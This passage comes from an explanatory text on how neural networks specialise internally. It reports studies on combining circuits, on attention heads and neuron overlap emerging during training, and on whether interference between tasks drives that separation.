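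Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by switching on every neuron that belonged to either one. Neither the repeating circuit nor the reversing circuit could echo a string by itself, but together they got 78% of echo examples right. The full model could already echo, so combining the two circuits may have only restored more of the neurons it uses for that. The result therefore doesn't show that the model builds echoing from repeating and reversing. Combining circuits could also hurt performance. The reversing circuit reversed 96% of strings correctly by itself, but only 45% when combined with the swapping circuit.

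The experiment analyses one operation at a time, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the copying calculation as a step within a longer sequence. The model was also small and trained only on this artificial dataset.

### Specialisation during training

Studies of finished models can't show when specialisation appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI systems work internally, describes attention heads as interchangeable at the start of training, because the architecture gives them equivalent roles, and as taking on different functions later. Induction heads, which help a model continue patterns from earlier in the text, form during a brief period when the model also gets much better at learning from its prompt. In another kind of language model, suppressing attention patterns that follow grammatical structure delayed the ability that normally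 appears after them.

The specialisation of attention heads is evidence that training can assign functions to parts that nobody labelled. However, designers divide each layer's attention into separate heads before training, so training doesn't have to create the boundaries between them.

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a model with 410 million weights from scratch and applied attribution patching at every step. Their main comparison was between three versions of the grammatical rule that requires "this" before a singular noun and "these" before a plural one. One version used nouns with regular plurals, another used irregular plurals, and the third put an adjective before the noun. They kept the top 1% of neurons for each version.

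Before training began, the lists for regular and irregular nouns shared 15% of their neurons, while each shared only about 3% with the list for the adjective version. By step 85, the overlap between the regular and irregular lists had reached 54%. It rose in two sharp jumps, near steps 18 and 80 in one run and near steps 23 and 74 in the other. The physical reasoning tasks, which the model wasn't yet learning, showed almost no grouping by domain.

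The overlap before training shows that a shared list of neurons from attribution patching doesn't necessarily mean a shared ability, because a network with random weights can't apply a grammatical rule. Similar prompts produce similar activity even in a random network, and attribution patching detects this similarity. The later growth in overlap is better evidence of learning, but it shows two very similar tasks coming to share neurons rather than different tasks coming to use separate ones.

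The lists also kept changing. In one run, 165 neurons were on both the regular and the irregular list at step 24 and again at step 80, while 1,124 entered and left this overlap at least three times. These results come from two runs of one model, cover fewer than 200 steps and leave many anomalies unexplained.

### What might cause the separation

Han and colleagues suggest that language models separate domains because this keeps different calculations from disrupting one another. If the same neurons carry several kinds of information at once, the signals may get mixed up. Updates for different domains may also interfere with one another during training.

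Li and Li reply that interference can't be the origin of the structure, since some of the structure exists before any learning. That rules out interference as the cause of the initial overlap, but not of the later separation. They also measured whether the two grammar tasks' gradients agreed on the shared neurons. In one run, agreement fell sharply while the shared group was growing, but in the other it fell much less, so the evidence for conflict is inconsistent.

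Neither study varied the amount of interference to see whether separation changed with it. A finished model could have the same structure because separate solutions were faster to learn, or because some feature of training acted like the sparsity penalties that separated calculations in small networks. Researchers would have to train otherwise similar models under different conditions to tell these explanations apart.

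Next-token prediction also differs from the final-answer loss in the digit example because it scores every token. If a training text says "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10", the model receives one error for the first 12 and another for the 10, so the text provides intermediate supervision without anyone adding labels. Grammar and arithmetic also receive partly separate scores, because some tokens depend mainly on grammar and others mainly on arithmetic. Bushnaq's objection is therefore less serious for a language model.

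To test how much this matters, researchers could train one language model on arithmetic problems with written-out steps and another on the same problems with only final answers, adapting the comparison suggested earlier for the digit sum.
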